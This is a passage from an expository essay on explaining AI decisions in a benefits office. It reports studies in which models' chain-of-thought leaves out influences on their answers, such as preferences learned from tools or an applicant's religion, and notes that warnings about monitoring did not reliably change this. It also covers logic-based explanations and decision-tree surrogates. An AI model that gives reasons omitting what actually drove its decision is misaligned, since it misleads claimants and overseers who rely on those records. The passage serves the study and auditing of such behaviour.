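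Whether a model's reasoning records an influence also depends on where the influence comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, as when an AI agent looks up somebody's emails. For answers that suited the preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded the decision to tailor the answer.

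All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a browsing history, than when they read a summary. The difference between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it. This is a problem for a benefits office, where a model would get most of its information by looking up files.

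### Biases that the reasoning does not mention

Ordinary features of an application, not just planted hints, can influence a decision without being cited in the model's reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. A separate language model read some of the applications and proposed features that might influence a decision. For each proposed feature, the researchers made two versions of each application that differed only in that feature, and compared the decisions. They reported a feature if it shifted the decisions significantly but was cited in the reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

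In otherwise identical applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where religion changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited it only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, the model treated the ratio as a decisive obstacle in the rejected version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approved version.

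Other effects included a preference for formal writing in loan applications. Whenever gender or race had an effect that was missing from the models' stated reasons, it favoured women or minority applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave open whether a given shift is unfair. Their method can detect bias only on features that a person or a model has proposed for testing. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour a feature, the method detected this in 34 of 40 trials.

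Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A short text cannot contain everything that went on in a large network, so the reasoning may only be incomplete. When they replaced each reasoning text that had failed the hint test with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so those texts had contributed to the result. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it.

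One experiment had small models answer the same question many times to distinguish omission from misreporting. If a model left out a hint only for lack of space, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 reasoning texts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When hints were hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

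This fairly corrects the claim that such reasoning is worthless, but it helps the benefits office less, because the office sends a claimant one letter, not sixteen. If her address influenced the decision and the letter does not mention it, she cannot contest its use, whether one calls the letter unfaithful or incomplete.

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements, which show how little a formal derivation can establish:

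- **Causal relevance:** changing a stated step would affect the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer really results from the stated steps.
- **Completeness:** the account includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards of reasoning.

A program that checks a reason record tests only soundness. An accurate record of a badly reasoned decision could fail that check, because it would contain the bad reasoning. Testing the other properties requires experiments on the model, and Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who presents a model's reasoning as an explanation also report such experiments. In a survey of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, they estimate that 21.7% relied on it as an account of how the model worked.

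### Features that provably fix the output

Instead of asking a model for its reasons, one can calculate which features of a case were enough to produce its output. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, surveys methods that do this with proofs. Let `v` be the list of features in the case, and let `κ` be the function that the model computes. A set of features `S` is sufficient if the following holds for every possible case `x`:

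`If x agrees with v on every feature in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).`

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any one is removed. A contrastive explanation is a set of features where changing only those features can change the output, but changing only some of them cannot.

Suppose a trained model uses a bad shortcut. It classifies a job as suitable if the job pays more than the old one or if the claimant lives north of the river, and it uses nothing else. The woman lives north of the river. Job a pays more, resembles her old work and requires a long journey. There are two abductive explanations for the output "suitable":

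- The job pays more.
- She lives north of the river.

The explanation about pay and the one about her address are each provably sufficient, but no valid rule makes her address a reason to call a job suitable. The office could publish the explanation about pay and omit the one about her address, and a proof would support what it published. The only contrastive explanation contains both features, because the output changes only if the pay is no higher and she also lives south of the river.

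The similarity of the work, by contrast, is a good reason that did not affect the decision. In the office's theory, similarity and higher pay together count in favor of suitability, but this model would give the same output whatever the work was like. A record that cites similarity would therefore justify the decision but not explain why the model made it.

Even if the model followed the office's theory exactly, the two kinds of "reason" would differ. The only abductive explanation for job a would be that the work is similar and better paid. It would leave out the long journey, because in that theory such a job is suitable with or without one, but a reason record has to include the journey because the office weighed it.

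The proofs are about the model itself, so they avoid the errors that come from imitating it. But they require a formal description of the model that an automated reasoner can handle, which may be impractical. In that case, Marques-Silva notes, one can use probabilities instead of exact proofs.

### Imitating a model with a decision tree

A decision tree is easier to analyse. It classifies a case through a series of tests, such as whether the journey takes more than three hours, and each path through the tree ends in an outcome. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that answers questions about such trees. The tool translates each path into linear constraints, which are equations and inequalities between weighted sums of the features. The explanation for a case is the rule formed by all the tests on its path. This rule can be longer than an abductive explanation, because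 some of the tests may make no difference to the outcome.

Users can add background knowledge as further constraints and can leave some features open. For example, the office could ask which jobs the tree would classify as suitable for any claimant over 60. It could also ask for the smallest change to job a that would make it unsuitable, with the woman's address held fixed. If the tree used the shortcut about the river, no change to the job would be enough, so the query would return no answer. An auditor could then tell that the decision had depended on something other than the job.

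If the tree itself makes the decisions, its rules are faithful. Often, though, the tree is a surrogate, trained to reproduce the outputs of a more complicated model. State and colleagues stress that their explanations then depend on fidelity, the share of cases in which the two agree. If the surrogate agrees with the model on 95% of the cases that follow a certain path, one claimant in twenty on that path gets an explanation for an outcome that the model did not produce.

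High fidelity does not guarantee that a surrogate uses the same grounds as the model either. In the welfare experiment, four of the six conditions reproduced 98.95% of the type A outcomes. A surrogate with only those four would have almost perfect fidelity to a system that applied all six, yet omit the other two. A surrogate can also include a legal condition that the model ignored. Explanations by precedent have a similar limit. The office can reduce the risk by measuring a surrogate's fidelity on cases that isolate one condition at a time, as Steging and colleagues did for their networks.

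### Does a sound justification suffice?

One could argue that none of this matters to the woman. If the office's theory is correct, its weighing statement has proper authority, and the facts about job a are true, then the job is suitable and a tribunal should uphold the decision. Hage's distinction between justifying and explanatory reasons supports this view. An official's irritation does not make a lawful refusal unlawful, and by the same argument, neither does a model's shortcut.

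This argument is strong when the theory settles the case, the office runs the derivation before it acts, and the office is willing to discard the model's output if the derivation fails. The derivation then determines whether the decision stands, and the record shows why the office let it stand. But the same theory could have decided the case without the model.

Even sound records can conceal unequal treatment. Suppose the law requires a benefits office to stop payments to everyone who refuses a suitable job, but the office examines only the claimants that a model selects. If the model selects only people who live north of the river, every record may be correct while people south of the river keep their payments after refusing the same jobs. No single record would reveal this, because the bias is in how the model selects claimants.

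The argument is weaker where the theory does not specify how to weigh the reasons. For example, if one of the two loan applications with the same debt ratio is approved and the other rejected, a formal record of the approval would need the premise that creditworthiness outweighs the debt, and a record of the rejection would need the opposite premise. Each derivation would be valid, and each applicant would receive a reasonable explanation. An auditor could find the contradiction by comparing the two records, but only if the office had both cases and they were otherwise alike. Someone with authority can prevent the contradiction by fixing the weighing statement before the model processes any applications.

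An unfaithful record also misleads people about future decisions. The office might tell the woman that job a would have been unsuitable if it had paid no more than her old one. That follows from the theory, but the model with the shortcut would still classify the job as suitable because of her address. If she relies on the letter and later refuses a job with a long journey and no higher pay, she could lose her payments again. A manager who used the records to estimate how many claimants a new pay rule would affect would be misled in the same way.

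So a sound justification is enough to defend a particular outcome, provided that the theory settles it, but not to show that the office treats people alike or will decide the next case as its letters would lead people to expect. To check that, the office has to test the model. It can change one recorded reason at a time and check that the output changes whenever the theory implies that it should. It can also change facts that should not count, such as the address, and check that the output stays the same. Changing only the woman's address would not reveal the model's shortcut, because the job still pays more and the output would stay the same. The shortcut appears only when the office changes the address in a case where the pay is no higher.
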